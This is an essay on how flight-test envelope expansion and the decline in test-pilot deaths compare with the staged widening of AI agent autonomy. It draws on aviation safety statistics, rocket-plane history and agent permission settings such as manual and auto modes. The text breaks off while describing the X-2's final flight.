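# Test-pilot deaths, step-by-step envelope expansion and the staged widening of AI agent autonomy

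## What a flight envelope is and what AI agent autonomy means

Envelope expansion is the part of flight testing in which a team takes a new or modified aircraft, in planned steps, from conditions its engineers understand well toward the limits of its design. The team studies the measurements from each step before flying the next. Flight testing became this methodical after the 1940s and 1950s, when many test pilots died. In 2023 a former flight test engineer suggested the same method for AI. AI developers now make what looks like a similar decision whenever they let AI agents, models that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer, do more of the developers' own work with less supervision.

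### Speed, altitude and load

A flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which tests have shown an aircraft to be safe. *Pushing the Envelope*, Gratton's article for pilots of light aircraft, similarly defines it as the speeds and loads at which somebody has demonstrated safe operation. An aircraft may well survive outside its envelope, but nobody has shown that it will.

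Engineers express the load as a load factor, the lift of the wings divided by the weight of the aircraft. In steady level flight, lift equals weight and the load factor is 1, or "1 g". Turning or pulling out of a dive takes more lift. *Flight Maneuvers & Gusts*, a textbook chapter from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, gives the load factor in a level turn as 1 divided by the cosine of the bank angle, so a turn banked at 60 degrees doubles the load on the wings. In a pull-up, the load rises with the square of the speed and falls as the curve becomes wider.

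The load factor is limited by the strength of the structure and by the stall. A wing stalls when it meets the oncoming air at too steep an angle, between 16 and 20 degrees for most designs. The airflow then separates from the upper surface and lift drops sharply. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, teaches in its pilots' handbook that an aircraft can stall at any speed, although pilots often think of stalling as flying too slowly. A pilot who pulls back hard in a 100-knot dive can stall an aircraft that is able to fly level at a much lower speed.

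The stall speed at any load factor follows from the equation for lift:

L = ½ρV²SC

Here ρ is the density of the air, V the speed, S the wing area and C a coefficient that rises with the angle of the wing until the stall. C is largest at the stall, so the most lift a wing can produce grows with the square of the speed. At the stall speed in level flight, V₁, the greatest possible lift equals the weight. At any other speed V the greatest possible load factor n is (V/V₁)², so the stall speed at load factor n is V₁√n.

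If a light aircraft stalls at 60 knots in level flight and has a structural limit of 3.8 g, the most that older US rules required of aircraft in the "normal" category, its manoeuvring speed is about 117 knots, which is 60 times the square root of 3.8. At that speed it can just reach 3.8 g without stalling first. At 80 knots, however hard the pilot pulls, the wing will stall at about 1.8 g, long before the structure is in danger. At 150 knots the wing could generate 6.25 g. Designers must build in a margin of 50 percent above the limit, but that only raises the required strength to 5.7 g, so an abrupt pull at 150 knots could break the aircraft. The pilots' association AOPA uses the same calculation to get a manoeuvring speed of 90 knots for an aircraft that stalls at 46.

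A formula gives this limit, but the finished envelope also needs measurements. Gratton describes how the designer and test pilot build it together. The designer chooses the load limits, and engineers check them by loading the wings on the ground. The designer also calculates the speed at which the wings would fail, subtracts a margin, and gives the result to the test pilot as the fastest speed anyone may fly. The test pilot carefully works up to that speed, measuring the stall speed along the way. If the aircraft starts to handle poorly below that speed, they agree on a lower maximum. Ordinary pilots get an even lower never-exceed speed, because only test pilots are supposed to fly up to the design figure.

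The result holds only for a particular aircraft and condition. Gratton gives the case of an ultralight whose envelope assumes a weight of 250 kilograms. At 290 kilograms, its 4 g limit falls below 3.5 g and its stall speed rises by 8 percent, so the diagram in the handbook no longer describes the aircraft.

Altitude matters because air thins with height, but it makes little difference for slow aircraft. An airspeed indicator responds to the pressure of the moving air, which also governs lift, so one diagram works at every height. For fast aircraft, the diagram must also account for the Mach number, which is the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound in the surrounding air. Sound travels at roughly 760 miles per hour near the ground and more slowly in colder air.

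Flight is subsonic below Mach 1, transonic close to it and supersonic above it. In transonic flight, air can flow past some parts of the aircraft faster than sound even when the aircraft itself is flying slower. Shock waves form and change the lift and drag. NASA warns students that it is "completely incorrect" to measure a drag coefficient at 200 miles per hour and use it at Mach 2, because compression of the air changes the physics between those speeds. A long record of safe flight at low speeds is therefore weak evidence that an aircraft will be safe at high speeds.

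### Test points and the people who fly them

A test point is one planned combination of speed, altitude, load and manoeuvre at which the team takes data. *Test Point Flow*, an appendix on running flight tests, treats it as the smallest unit of the work and divides it into a setup, a procedure and a recovery. The crew establishes the right conditions, carries out the procedure to produce the data, and then follows the planned recovery to bring the aircraft safely back to normal flight.

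Build-up means ordering test points from least to most hazardous, so that each one informs the decision to fly the next. The 1995 NATO handbook *Introduction to Flight Test Engineering*, edited by Stoliker, includes a chapter by J. J. Meijer on tests for flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the airflow and can destroy an aircraft within seconds. In Meijer's procedure, the team starts where its analysis predicts no trouble and takes smaller steps as it nears the predicted limit. It compares each result with the prediction and, if the two differ significantly, stops until somebody has explained why. This last rule matters because even a safe result, if unexpected, shows that the engineers' model of the aircraft is wrong, and they rely on that model to judge that the next step is safe.

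Speed is only one way to order the points. At Edwards Air Force Base in California, where the US Air Force does much of its flight testing, teams that plan steep dives also use a "time safety margin", a measure of the risk of hitting the ground. The *412th Test Wing Test Safety Handbook* (Demsher, 2025) requires these teams to explain to reviewers how the margin shaped their build-up, and cautions reviewers to examine the assumptions behind the number as well as the number itself.

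The test pilot flies the manoeuvres. The flight test engineer helps plan them, decides what to measure and, in many tests, watches the safety-critical readings from a ground control room and advises the pilot by radio. Bowles's *An Inside Look* describes how the Air Force's Test Pilot School teaches the two jobs together. In one exercise, students must design a test to find out whether an F-16 could go out of control when its wings meet the air at steep angles. Student pilots fly the test with an instructor in the back seat, and student engineers monitor it from the ground. In the last exercise of the year, they treat a familiar transport aircraft as a new type that nobody has flown. David Vanhoy, the school's technical director, told Bowles that "the priority of every first flight is to land safely", with exploring the aircraft's performance left for later.

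### What an AI agent may do without asking

An AI agent takes actions with software tools, looks at the results and picks further actions until it finishes the task or somebody stops it. Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can edit files, run commands and connect to the network. An agent's wrong command may delete a folder before anyone reads the command, whereas a chatbot only produces text for a person to read, so its wrong answer does nothing until someone acts on it.

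The simplest safeguard is a permission prompt, which halts the program before an action until the user approves or refuses it. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the Claude Code documentation, lists several settings that differ in how often this happens. In manual mode, the program stops before most edits, commands and network connections. Another mode lets the agent edit files in its working folder freely, and the user reviews the changes afterwards. The least restrictive mode skips nearly all the checks. Auto mode falls between these two and uses a second AI model to approve or block actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this as lowering the risk without removing it.

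How often a person checks on an agent is only one part of its autonomy. A developer can also give the agent more tools, such as the ability to send messages or start other programs, and wider access to files, passwords and outside systems. The developer can let it run for a night instead of ten minutes, or run a hundred copies instead of one. Anthropic's documentation distinguishes between permission modes, which determine whether the agent must ask before it acts, and a sandbox, a sealed-off area of the computer that limits what an action can reach once it runs.

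These dimensions interact, much as speed and load factor do. An agent that works unsupervised all night on a copy of some files with no network connection can do limited damage. The same agent with passwords to the company's main systems could do a great deal of damage in a minute, even if a person with fifty other requests waiting nominally approves each step. For the aircraft, the rule V₁√n can be used to calculate exactly how one limit moves when another quantity changes, but developers have no comparable formula for how much access becomes dangerous at a given level of supervision.

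Developers are usually the first users of their own agents. Internal use, in which a developer uses its own models for its own work, often begins before anyone outside has the model. This looks like staged exposure, in which a few prepared people meet a hazard in small, measured steps before many people do. A test crew does this when it flies an aircraft years before passengers board it. Does a developer do the same when it widens what an agent may do in internal use?

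Flight testing involves more than being the first to try something. A test team predicts a limit before approaching it, measures something that should change on the way there, and has someone who can halt the test. The danger falls mainly on people who have trained for it and agreed to it. A developer that gives an agent new powers because the old ones caused no visible trouble is taking steps of a sort, but its process may have none of these features.

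### O'Connor's proposal of 2023

Michael O'Connor, a US Space Force major who had worked as a flight test engineer at Edwards, argued in December 2023 for applying aviation's methods to AI. His opinion article for the defence news site Breaking Defense, *The Right Stuff for AI*, recommended design standards that take account of the human operator, tests on realistic tasks, and envelope expansion. At the time, agents did not yet work unsupervised for long stretches, and O'Connor was writing about AI products in general, from medical and military systems to software that picks a recipe for dinner. He did not discuss what developers might let AI do inside their own companies.

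O'Connor says testing starts in what testers call the "heart of the envelope", the conditions in which they have most confidence in the design and their models of it. After taxi tests on the ground, the first flight is often just a take-off, a short circuit around the airfield and a landing. Testers then move to more demanding conditions one step at a time until they have shown that the aircraft performs safely at its design limits. The results determine what regular operators may do. He adds that a fighter's ability to reach Mach 2 is no reason to fly it that fast outside rare operational need.

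He wanted an AI system's envelope to specify where people should use the system and which of its behaviours are acceptable. Software could enforce these limits, or at least alert an operator when the system crosses one. Where neither was possible, people would have to follow procedures to keep the system within its limits. He also wanted testers to keep checking whether the limits were safe, because a limit that usually keeps people safe may sometimes fail.

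O'Connor raised several problems with his own proposal. An AI system's envelope may have many more dimensions than an aircraft's, and it may keep changing if the system goes on learning. The same input can also produce different outputs for reasons nobody can see, so a system may misbehave well inside the boundaries testers have set. This seems the most serious of his caveats, since an envelope is meant to tell ordinary users where they can rely on the system. Repeating each test helps, but slowly, because an agent that fails 3 percent of the time will still pass 100 independent trials in a row about one time in twenty.

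He also conceded that AI systems were far harder to analyse than even the most complex aircraft, and did not claim to know why. The difficulty might come from the nature of AI, a lack of instruments for measuring it, or the field's youth. In the last two cases, better instruments and more experience would in time make AI testing more like flight testing, but a difficulty inherent in AI might never go away. O'Connor was hopeful, and pointed to medicine, where long investment and testing have produced real insight into the human body even though it remains complex.

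O'Connor's remaining caveat was that software companies tolerated risks that flight testers would not, because programmers can repair software much faster than engineers can rebuild a flawed prototype and because AI failures had so far rarely killed anyone. He expected that difference to shrink as AI moved into vehicles and the vehicles gained more autonomy.

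## How many test pilots died, and why the number fell

No complete count exists of the test pilots who died in the 1940s and 1950s. The firmest figure comes from *Ad Inexplorata* (1996), an official history of Edwards by the Air Force Flight Test Center History Office. It reports at least 13 deaths in 1948 at the base, then called Muroc, but describes the surviving records as very incomplete.

Test flying later became much safer, probably in large part for reasons other than envelope expansion. Flying of every kind became safer over the same years, including routine flights on which nobody was widening an envelope.

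### Deaths at Edwards

The 13 deaths may include flight engineers and other crew as well as test pilots. One bomber crash that June killed five people, which would be more than a third of the total.

A death rate also depends on the number of people at risk. When the Air Force chose a pilot for the X-1 rocket plane in 1947, its Flight Test Division had 125 pilots, according to the Air Force Flight Test Center History Office's *Other Voices*. Thirteen deaths among 125 pilots would mean that about one in ten died in a year, but these numbers describe different groups. The division ran its flying from Wright Field in Ohio, and only some of its pilots worked at Muroc. Pilots from aircraft manufacturers and from NACA, the civilian research agency that later became NASA, also flew and died at Muroc. The true rate could be well above or well below one in ten.

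Place names give another rough indication of how many test pilots died. Several Air Force bases are named after pilots who died testing aircraft (American Legion, 2026), and Doidge, in *A Eulogy for Edwards AFB*, describes local schools named after two men who died in the crash of a B-50 bomber in 1951. Chuck Yeager, the pilot who flew the X-1 past the speed of sound, writes on his website, in *I Never Lost a Pilot While Flying Chase*, that more than 51 streets are named after people who died in flight tests. That figure is not a reliable minimum for the death toll, because some of the people honoured may have died of other causes. Smith and Robinson (2010), in *Edwards moves forward to restore historic street names*, quote a base planner who says the streets honour people who made significant contributions to the Air Force and to Edwards.

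Life insurers had a financial reason to measure the danger of flying. The Society of Actuaries' *Report of the Committee on Aviation* (1956) contains death rates for many kinds of pilot, but its index of the groups studied since 1940, which includes crop dusters, flight surgeons and autogiro pilots, has no entry for test pilots. The Society of Actuaries' *Report of the Committee on Aviation* (1960) put civil test flights in a leftover category with hunting, trapping and ferry flights.

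According to the actuaries' military figures, about 27 of every 1,000 US Air Force fighter pilots died in flying each year from 1951 to 1954, compared with about 8 of every 1,000 bomber pilots. Test pilots had more experience than most fighter pilots but flew newer and less proven aircraft, so their risk was probably at least as high as that of fighter pilots, though no table confirms this.

### Two figures from *The Right Stuff*

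In place of a reliable death rate for test pilots, popular histories often use two figures from Tom Wolfe's *The Right Stuff*, the 1979 bestseller about test pilots and the first American astronauts. Neither figure measures that rate. The first is that 62 pilots died in 36 weeks of 1952, and the second is that a pilot had a 23 percent chance of dying in an accident.

The 62 appear to be fighter pilots in training across the Air Force. Smithsonian magazine's *Neil Armstrong's X-15 flight over Pasadena* instead reports that 62 pilots died at Edwards during nine months of 1952, and adds that the number is not a typo. The same article changes the 13 deaths of 1948 to the deaths of 13 test pilots.

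The Edwards version is hard to believe. Sixty-two deaths in 36 weeks is about 90 a year. At the actuaries' rate of 27 per 1,000, that many deaths would require roughly 3,300 fighter pilots. A national training programme during the Korean War could have involved that many pilots. At a test base, 62 deaths would have equalled half of the 1947 Flight Test Division.

The 23 percent figure is for Navy pilots who flew for a whole career, usually taken as 20 years. Macmillan's page for *The Right Stuff* repeats a similar claim from Wolfe's foreword, that almost one in four career Navy pilots died in accidents as late as 1970. *A Look at the Mercury Seven*, on the popular history site Flashbak, changes the claim again, stating that a quarter of the test pilots of the 1950s died.

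The 23 percent figure is plausible for Navy careers. The actuaries put the yearly death rate for Navy and Marine pilots from 1952 to 1955 at about 30 per 1,000 for those under 25, 12 per 1,000 for those aged 25 to 29, 8 per 1,000 for those in their early thirties and just under 4 per 1,000 for older pilots. These rates exclude deaths from enemy action. A pilot who started at 22 and flew for 20 years at those rates would have had about a 20 percent chance of dying. Including deaths during training, which the table omits, would raise that slightly.

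But the risk was already falling. The same calculation gives about 15 percent with the rates for 1956 to 1959, and about 12 percent with the rates for 1959 alone. A claim that held for men who began flying in the early 1950s would therefore have overstated the risk for those who began at the end of the decade, unless the rates rose again.

The Air Force Flight Test Center History Office, at Edwards itself, also considers Wolfe's picture of the base somewhat exaggerated. His opening chapter is more useful for its account of how pilots died. It follows the Navy pilot Pete Conrad and his wife through a run of fatal accidents in the 1950s, and describes eight of them separately. Three of the accidents killed members of Conrad's first squadron, before or just after he left it to train as a test pilot. At the Navy's test centre, two pilots crashed while coming in to land and another passed out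 because his oxygen system was missing a hose. One man ejected from a damaged fighter over the airfield, but his parachute never opened.

Only one of the eight was clearly carrying out a demanding test. He flew into the ground while reading out his instruments in a steep dive. Wolfe wrote this as a story and chose the cases for their effect, so they aren't a representative sample. Still, they show that test pilots also died from the ordinary hazards of military flying.

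### What went wrong in the known cases

Flight near the speed of sound caused some of the best-known deaths. The British company de Havilland built three DH.108s, small jets with swept wings and no horizontal tail, and all three crashed, killing their pilots. Geoffrey de Havilland Jr., the son of the company's founder, died in September 1946 when his aircraft broke up at high speed over the Thames Estuary, probably after it began to pitch violently. Another DH.108 broke up in the air in February 1950, and the last crashed that May during stall tests.

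Engineers at the time could do little to predict such dangers. Their wind tunnels "choked" as the air around a model approached the speed of sound, so they produced little useful data at the speeds where fighter pilots had been losing control in dives. According to the Air Force Flight Test Center History Office, many theorists thought that drag would become infinite at Mach 1. Meijer's rule of stopping when a result differs from the prediction would have been hard to apply without reliable predictions, and taking smaller steps could not have fully made up for the lack of them.

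The bomber that crashed in June 1948 was the YB-49, a jet prototype built as one large wing with no fuselage or tail. It broke apart in the air during performance tests northwest of Muroc. The Historical Marker Database lists five dead and gives the date as 5 June. One of the dead was Captain Glen Edwards, and the Air Force renamed the base after him in December 1949. The U.S. Air Force's *Capt. Glen W. Edwards* also records the breakup but gives no cause. According to *Glen Edwards*, a page from Lancaster MOAH, a museum near the base, Edwards had already noted that the aircraft was unstable and hard to control. If this account is right, the team had a warning before the last flight, but the page puts the crash in the wrong month, so it needs some caution.

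Other deaths had nothing to do with the edge of the envelope. Howard Lilly, a NACA pilot, died at Muroc in May 1948 when the compressor of his D-558-I, a high-speed research jet, broke up just after take-off and cut the lines to the controls. Ten years later, Captain Iven Kincheloe, the Air Force's chosen lead pilot for the X-15 rocket plane, lost the engine of his F-104 fighter on take-off. Edwards Air Force Base's *This week in Edwards history* (2017) attributes his death to an unsuccessful ejection. Early F-104s fired the seat downward, which gave a pilot near the ground little chance of survival.

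A careful build-up would have done little for Lilly or Kincheloe, because their engines failed just after take-off, a risk on every test flight. A more reliable engine might have saved either man, and a better ejection seat might have saved Kincheloe.

### Routine flying became safer too

The US military calls its gravest accidents Class A mishaps. The category covers any accident that kills someone, leaves someone permanently and totally disabled, destroys an aircraft or does damage above a set sum, which was $1 million in the early 2000s. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Plague of Accidents* (2004) traces the rate for the whole US Air Force:

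| Year | Class A mishaps per 100,000 flying hours |
|---|---|
| 1947 | 44.22 |
| 1959 | below 10 for the first time |
| 1983 | below 2 for the first time |
| 2003 | 1.39 |

The rate fell by more than three quarters in the first 12 years. Most of these hours came from training, transport and patrol flights, well inside envelopes that test pilots had already established.

The death rate among fighter pilots fell in the same way. It was still 26 per 1,000 in 1954, after the Korean War had ended, but the Society of Actuaries put it at 18.7 in 1956 and 9.6 in 1959. If test pilots' risk had fallen only as fast as that of ordinary fighter pilots, it would have dropped by almost two thirds in five years without any change in how they tested aircraft.

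To credit staged testing with more than this, a historian would have to show that safety improved faster in test flying than in routine flying. That would require yearly counts of test deaths and test hours from the 1940s onward, but the Edwards records are incomplete even for deaths.

The two trends are partly connected, however. In the early 1950s, Air Force test pilots measured the performance and stability of the first production aircraft of each type, and their results went into the handbook for regular pilots. More careful testing could therefore prevent accidents years later in squadrons that did no testing. Some of the decline in routine accidents may be due to flight testing, though the size of this effect is hard to judge.

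### Explanations for the decline

Engines are a strong candidate for explaining the fall in deaths. Early jet engines often flamed out, which means that combustion stopped and the engine lost thrust. Muroc suited them because a pilot without power could glide down almost anywhere on the 44 square miles of Rogers Dry Lake. America's first jet, the XP-59A, went through its whole experimental test programme there from 1942 without a serious mishap. Its engineers recorded no more than about 20 measurements, sent none to the ground by radio, and gauged the force on the control stick with a modified fish scale. The lake bed seems to have protected the pilots more than the instruments did, although the XP-59A's disappointing performance meant that it never took them very far beyond known flight conditions.

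Engine reliability problems still caused many F-15 and F-16 crashes in the mid-1990s, until an improvement programme reduced them. Air & Space Forces Magazine also reports that from 1993 to 2002, the Air Force lost 85 aircraft and 18 lives to failures of engines and other systems. Over the same period, the Air Force lost 127 aircraft and 244 lives to human error, about nine times as many deaths per aircraft. After an engine failure in flight, the crew often has time to eject, but a pilot who has lost track of the terrain may fly into a hillside without knowing anything is wrong.

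This difference also helps separate the effect of ejection seats from other causes. A crash that destroys an aircraft is a Class A mishap even if the pilot ejects safely. Better seats can therefore reduce deaths while leaving the Class A rate almost unchanged, so the steep fall in that rate must mostly reflect fewer crashes. In the year to mid-1960, the Navy's accident rate fell by 25 percent overall and by 43 percent in operations from aircraft carriers. Similarly, the Navy gave most of the credit for its record to pilot training, according to the Society of Actuaries, which also counted new devices for ejecting at low level as a factor.

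Test pilots' training changed as well. The Air Force moved its test pilot school to Edwards in 1951 and wanted applicants with a solid engineering background. Students learned to hold airspeed to the nearest knot and studied subjects such as supersonic aerodynamics and differential calculus. Pilots with this training can recognise an odd response from the aircraft and describe it precisely to the designers. This makes staged testing more effective, because how much designers learn from each step depends on the quality of the observations.

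Telemetry, the transmission of measurements by radio during a flight, is also hard to credit separately from staged testing, because flight testers use it to decide whether to take the next step. In 1942, the standard recorder was a camera pointed at a spare instrument panel in the gun bay, and engineers could study its film only after landing. Five years later, the X-1 carried about 500 pounds of recording equipment but had limited telemetry. Once engineers on the ground could watch a reading change, they could warn the pilot before the next test point instead of working out the cause after a crash.

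Simulators let pilots rehearse a flight and its emergencies on the ground, but they can also mislead. In April 1962, Neil Armstrong was testing a device in the X-15 that was supposed to limit the load on the aircraft to 5 g. According to Smithsonian magazine, which draws on James Hansen's biography of Armstrong, he held the nose up and waited for the device to act, but the flight did not match his simulations and it never engaged. The X-15 climbed back into air too thin for its control surfaces to work and carried him over Pasadena, some 45 miles south of the dry lakes. He was still high enough to glide back and land.

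A simpler explanation is that pilots now test fewer new aircraft. In the ten years to mid-1951, more than 40 types made their first flights over the dry lake at Muroc. Many were crude attempts to fit jet engines to older designs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Flight-Test Transformation* (2012) contrasts the overlapping programmes of the 1950s and 1960s with modern work, much of which keeps existing aircraft up to date. Fewer first flights mean fewer deaths, even if each flight is as dangerous as before.

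Canadian insurance data show how much this kind of change can affect a death rate. The rate for part-time pilots in the Royal Canadian Air Force's reserve fell by about half in the late 1950s, which the Society of Actuaries attributed to their flying jets less. Per hour flown, jet pilots in the Canadian force died at more than six times the rate of pilots of other aircraft.

Programmes also became slower and less repetitive. The F-86 fighter entered service 16 months after its prototype first flew. At that time the manufacturer and the Air Force took turns running as many as eight phases of testing, and often repeated each other's work. The Air Force cut the phases to three broad categories in 1958. From 1972 it used combined test forces, in which military and company pilots and engineers work together from the start. Curtis Bedke, a retired commander of the test centre, told the magazine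 that this ensures "testing is done once, and done right". Combined testing leaves fewer risky flights and more time to study each result.

### Evidence for staged testing

Test programs were using planned steps before deaths became rare. The Air Force Flight Test Center History Office distinguishes the research flights made with NACA at Muroc in the late 1940s, which it describes as very methodical, from hurried evaluations of aircraft that the Air Force might buy. The evaluations made up most of the flying. If the deaths and flying hours of 1948 could be divided between the two kinds of work, comparing their death rates would be a fair test of the methodical approach. Lilly's death in a research aircraft shows that this approach did not prevent every death.

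Amateur builders offer a more recent comparison. The Air Force Test Center reports from national accident data that home-built and experimental aircraft have a disproportionate share of fatal accidents, and that the first 50 hours of a newly built one are particularly dangerous. Accidents also become more frequent just after an owner modifies an aircraft. Investigators often conclude that a thorough test programme with a competent test pilot would have reduced the number of deaths. These owners have access to modern engines and knowledge of aerodynamics, so better technology has not removed the danger of flying a new aircraft. However, their inexperience and workmanship may explain part of the difference.

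The best record from professional testing is the F-15's. Its combined test force at Edwards flew more than 40,000 hours over 29 years without a serious mishap. At the Air Force's 1947 rate, that many hours would have produced about 18 Class A mishaps. The record is less remarkable when compared with modern routine flying. At 2 mishaps per 100,000 hours, a force flying 40,000 hours would average 0.8 mishaps and would have none about 45 percent of the time. Even at a true rate of 7.5 per 100,000, several times the modern average, one force in twenty would have no mishaps in 40,000 hours.

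The F-15 figures therefore show that test flying had become far safer than ordinary flying was in 1947, but not whether it was as safe as ordinary flying in its own day. The test centre also says that no other fighter has come close to this record, so other test forces have presumably done worse. The total does not separate hours spent expanding the envelope from hours spent on less risky work.

### Recent deaths

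*Service Before Self*, a 2010 article in the magazine Occupational Health & Safety, puts test-pilot deaths at one every two to three years, down from one a week during the world wars. It gives no source for either number and does not specify whether they cover the Air Force, the United States or the world. The article opens with the death of David Cooley, a test pilot with 21 years' experience, whose F-22 fighter crashed near Edwards Air Force Base in March 2009. In 2011, a Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed during a take-off test, killing all four people on board.

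In June 2026, a B-52 bomber on a test flight crashed shortly after taking off from Edwards, killing all eight people aboard, according to AP's *What to know about Edwards Air Force Base*. At one death every two to three years, eight deaths would take 16 to 24 years. When fatal accidents are this rare, the loss of one large crew can change the average for a generation, and a decade without a crash is weak evidence that the risk has gone.

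## Large and small steps in the rocket-plane programmes, 1946 to 1968

Records of individual research flights at Edwards are more revealing than death counts, which can't show how much planned steps protected test pilots. Between 1946 and 1968, pilots there went from just below the speed of sound to more than six times that speed in a series of experimental aircraft, most of them rocket planes. Some of the most dangerous steps in speed were small. For several of these flights, engineers left accounts of what they had measured and calculated beforehand.

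### The X-1 and its elevator

Pilots from Bell Aircraft, which built the X-1, showed that it flew safely up to Mach 0.8 before Yeager took over. According to the Air Force Flight Test Center History Office, he reached Mach 1.06 on his ninth powered flight, on 14 October 1947. That is an average gain of about Mach 0.03 per flight. Because there was so little wind-tunnel data, the previous flight was the best guide to the next one.

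The main surprise came at about Mach 0.94, when Yeager pulled back on the control wheel to raise the nose and nothing happened. The X-1's elevator, a hinged flap at the back of its horizontal tail, normally moved the nose up and down. At low speeds, moving the flap changes the air pressure over the whole tail, because pressure changes spread forward through the air at the speed of sound. Near Mach 1, the air over the X-1's tail was moving faster than sound, and a shock wave had settled close to the hinge. Pressure changes from the elevator could not travel forward past the shock, so the elevator affected only a small part of the tail.

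Bell had also given the pilot a motor that tilted the whole horizontal tail, mainly for slow adjustments. Jack Ridley, the engineer and pilot who worked with Yeager, suggested using small movements of the tail to steer. Yeager tried this at lower speeds before he relied on it near Mach 1, and it gave him enough control to go on. *Selected Examples of NACA/NASA Supersonic Flight Research* (Saltzman and Ayers, 1995) discusses the adjustable tail first among the ways to overcome the barriers to supersonic flight.

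Small steps worked well here partly because the failure was mild. The X-1 flew on steadily without a working elevator, so Yeager could shut down the engine, glide home and describe what had happened. He also had a second way to raise and lower the nose. In later failures, pilots had only a few seconds to act and no backup control.

### Inertia coupling and the warning of 1948

On 12 December 1953, Yeager flew the X-1A, a longer successor to the X-1, to Mach 2.44. His previous flight in it had reached about Mach 1.9, and Bell's engineers had warned that the aircraft might become unstable above Mach 2.3. Soon after reaching its top speed, the X-1A went out of control and fell about 50,000 feet before Yeager recovered and landed.

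The History Office attributes this near-loss to inertia coupling, in which a fast roll makes a long, heavy fuselage swing violently in pitch (nose up and down) and yaw (nose left and right). But Richard Day, a NACA engineer who worked on most of these programmes, dates the problem's first appearance to 1954 and leaves the X-1A out of his list of incidents. His *Coupling Dynamics in Aircraft* (1997) also shows that one kind of instability can set off another within seconds. The exact cause is therefore less certain for the X-1A than for the aircraft that followed it.

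Phillips (1948), in *Effect of Steady Rolling on Longitudinal and Directional Stability*, had already worked out a theory of inertia coupling at NACA's Langley laboratory five years before Yeager's flight. He was concerned that designers were giving fast aircraft short, light wings and putting most of the weight in the fuselage, and that these aircraft flew high, where thin air gives the tail less to push against.

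An aircraft usually flies with its nose pointing slightly above its direction of travel. If the pilot rolls it quickly, it tends to turn around the direction of travel, so the heavy nose and tail swing in circles around that line. As they swing, they tend to move outward, which pushes the fuselage further out of line with the airflow. The tail surfaces push it back, as the tail of a weathervane does. The outward effect grows with the square of the roll rate. Above a critical rate, it exceeds the tail's restoring effect in either pitch or yaw, whichever is weaker, and the fuselage swings out.

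Phillips expressed the strength of the restoring effect as a natural frequency, which is how fast the nose swings back and forth if something disturbs it. A stiffer response means a higher frequency. Let P be the natural frequency in pitch, Y the natural frequency in yaw and R the roll rate, all in radians per second. In his simplest case, with all the weight along the fuselage and no damping, the aircraft diverges when

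(P² − R²)(Y² − R²) < 0

This is true only when R lies between P and Y. For example, an aircraft with natural frequencies of 1.5 in yaw and 3 in pitch would be unstable at roll rates between about 86 and 172 degrees per second, but stable at slower or faster rates. If P and Y were equal, no roll rate would cause this instability. Phillips compared this to a rotating shaft with a flattened cross-section, which has two critical speeds because it bends more easily in one direction than in the other.

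Phillips also showed why the danger grows with altitude. For a given movement of the ailerons, the flaps on the wings that make an aircraft roll, the roll rate depends mostly on true airspeed and hardly changes with altitude, but the natural frequencies fall as the air thins. He calculated that an existing research aircraft in a fairly brisk roll at Mach 0.8 would become unstable above about 28,000 feet if it had little stability in pitch, or above 46,000 feet if it had twice as much. A pilot could therefore lose control in a roll that had been safe at the same Mach number at a lower altitude.

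Phillips expected most rolls of up to 90 degrees to end before the nose had swung far, but thought a full 360-degree roll might be dangerous. Realistic amounts of damping would slow the divergence only slightly. He recommended giving fast-rolling aircraft plenty of stability in both pitch and yaw, since keeping the two equal would be difficult. Fuel and cargo shift an aircraft's centre of gravity, which changes its stability in pitch.

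Phillips's model assumed a constant roll rate and left out the rolling that sideslip (air meeting the aircraft partly from the side) can cause. The USAF Test Pilot School's *Roll Coupling* (1989) objects to the name "inertial coupling" for a related reason, which is that aerodynamics as well as inertia contribute to the divergence. Phillips had still identified which kind of aircraft was at risk, and in which manoeuvre. According to Day, engineers treated his paper as an intellectual exercise until aircraft began to go out of control.

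### Two rolls in the X-3

The data came from a flight on 27 October 1954. The X-3 was a jet with stubby wings and a long, needle-nosed fuselage. Its makers had hoped for Mach 2, but its engines were so weak that it could exceed Mach 1 only in a dive. On that flight, its tenth for NACA, the pilot Joe Walker made two abrupt rolls at about 30,000 feet without moving the rudder.

At Mach 0.92, the nose swung widely in pitch and yaw. The loads were not excessive, so Walker went on to the next test point, a similar roll at Mach 1.05. The sideslip reached 20 degrees and the nose dropped to 13 degrees below the airflow. Walker pulled back and overshot to 19 degrees above it. The load peaked at about 7 g, and the sideways load reached its design limit of 2 g. When he returned the controls to neutral, the motion died away.

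Walker flew the second roll only 0.13 Mach faster than the first. At the same height, that made the aerodynamic forces about 30 percent greater. Nobody on the programme could explain why the aircraft had behaved as it did in the first roll, so Meijer's rule of stopping at an unexplained result would have ended the test there.

The X-3's many instruments also gave NACA the data it needed. They showed the sideslip beginning to grow as the roll rate reached its critical value, which engineers calculated as 2.5 radians (about 143 degrees) per second. NACA published the data within four months, along with results from the F-100A, a fighter already in production. Coupling had destroyed several F-100As and killed North American Aviation's chief test pilot, George Welch. NACA's report cited only Phillips's paper.

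The remedy also supported his theory. From October to December 1954, the NACA pilot Scott Crossfield flew an F-100A with three different vertical tails. The largest, with 27.5 percent more area than the original, roughly doubled the aircraft's stability in yaw and made the swings much smaller. Day reports that F-100As with the larger tail had little or no further trouble with coupling.

Walker was more careful when he tested the YF-102, a delta-winged fighter, in 1955. He ended his first rolls when the sideslip reached about 10 degrees, and the aircraft recovered at once. Despite this gradual approach, he lost control for a few seconds in a later roll at 39,500 feet, when the sideslip grew to 30 degrees even after he reversed the ailerons. That was further than the X-3 had swung, but the thin air at that altitude kept the loads low enough to survive.

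### What engineers knew before the X-2's last flight

Bell designed the X-2, a rocket plane with swept wings, for flight at about Mach 3. By the summer of 1956, its engineers and pilots had a simple flight simulator, which Yeager had lacked for the X-1A. Day, NACA's project engineer for the X-2, had made it from an Air Force analog computer, with a control stick and a screen.

The simulator suited envelope expansion well. During each flight, the pilot briefly moved a control, and instruments recorded the aircraft's response. Engineers used these "control pulses" to calculate how stable the aircraft was at that speed. They entered the results into the simulator, along with an estimate of how much stability the aircraft would lose at the next speed. The pilot could then try out the next flight on the ground.

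On 23 July 1956, Frank "Pete" Everest flew the X-2 to Mach 2.87. He reported that its controls were only marginally effective at high speed. But no pilot had performed control pulses above Mach 2.4, so engineers had no measured stability data beyond that speed. They relied instead on wind-tunnel results and theory, which predicted that stability in yaw, already dangerously low, would keep falling.

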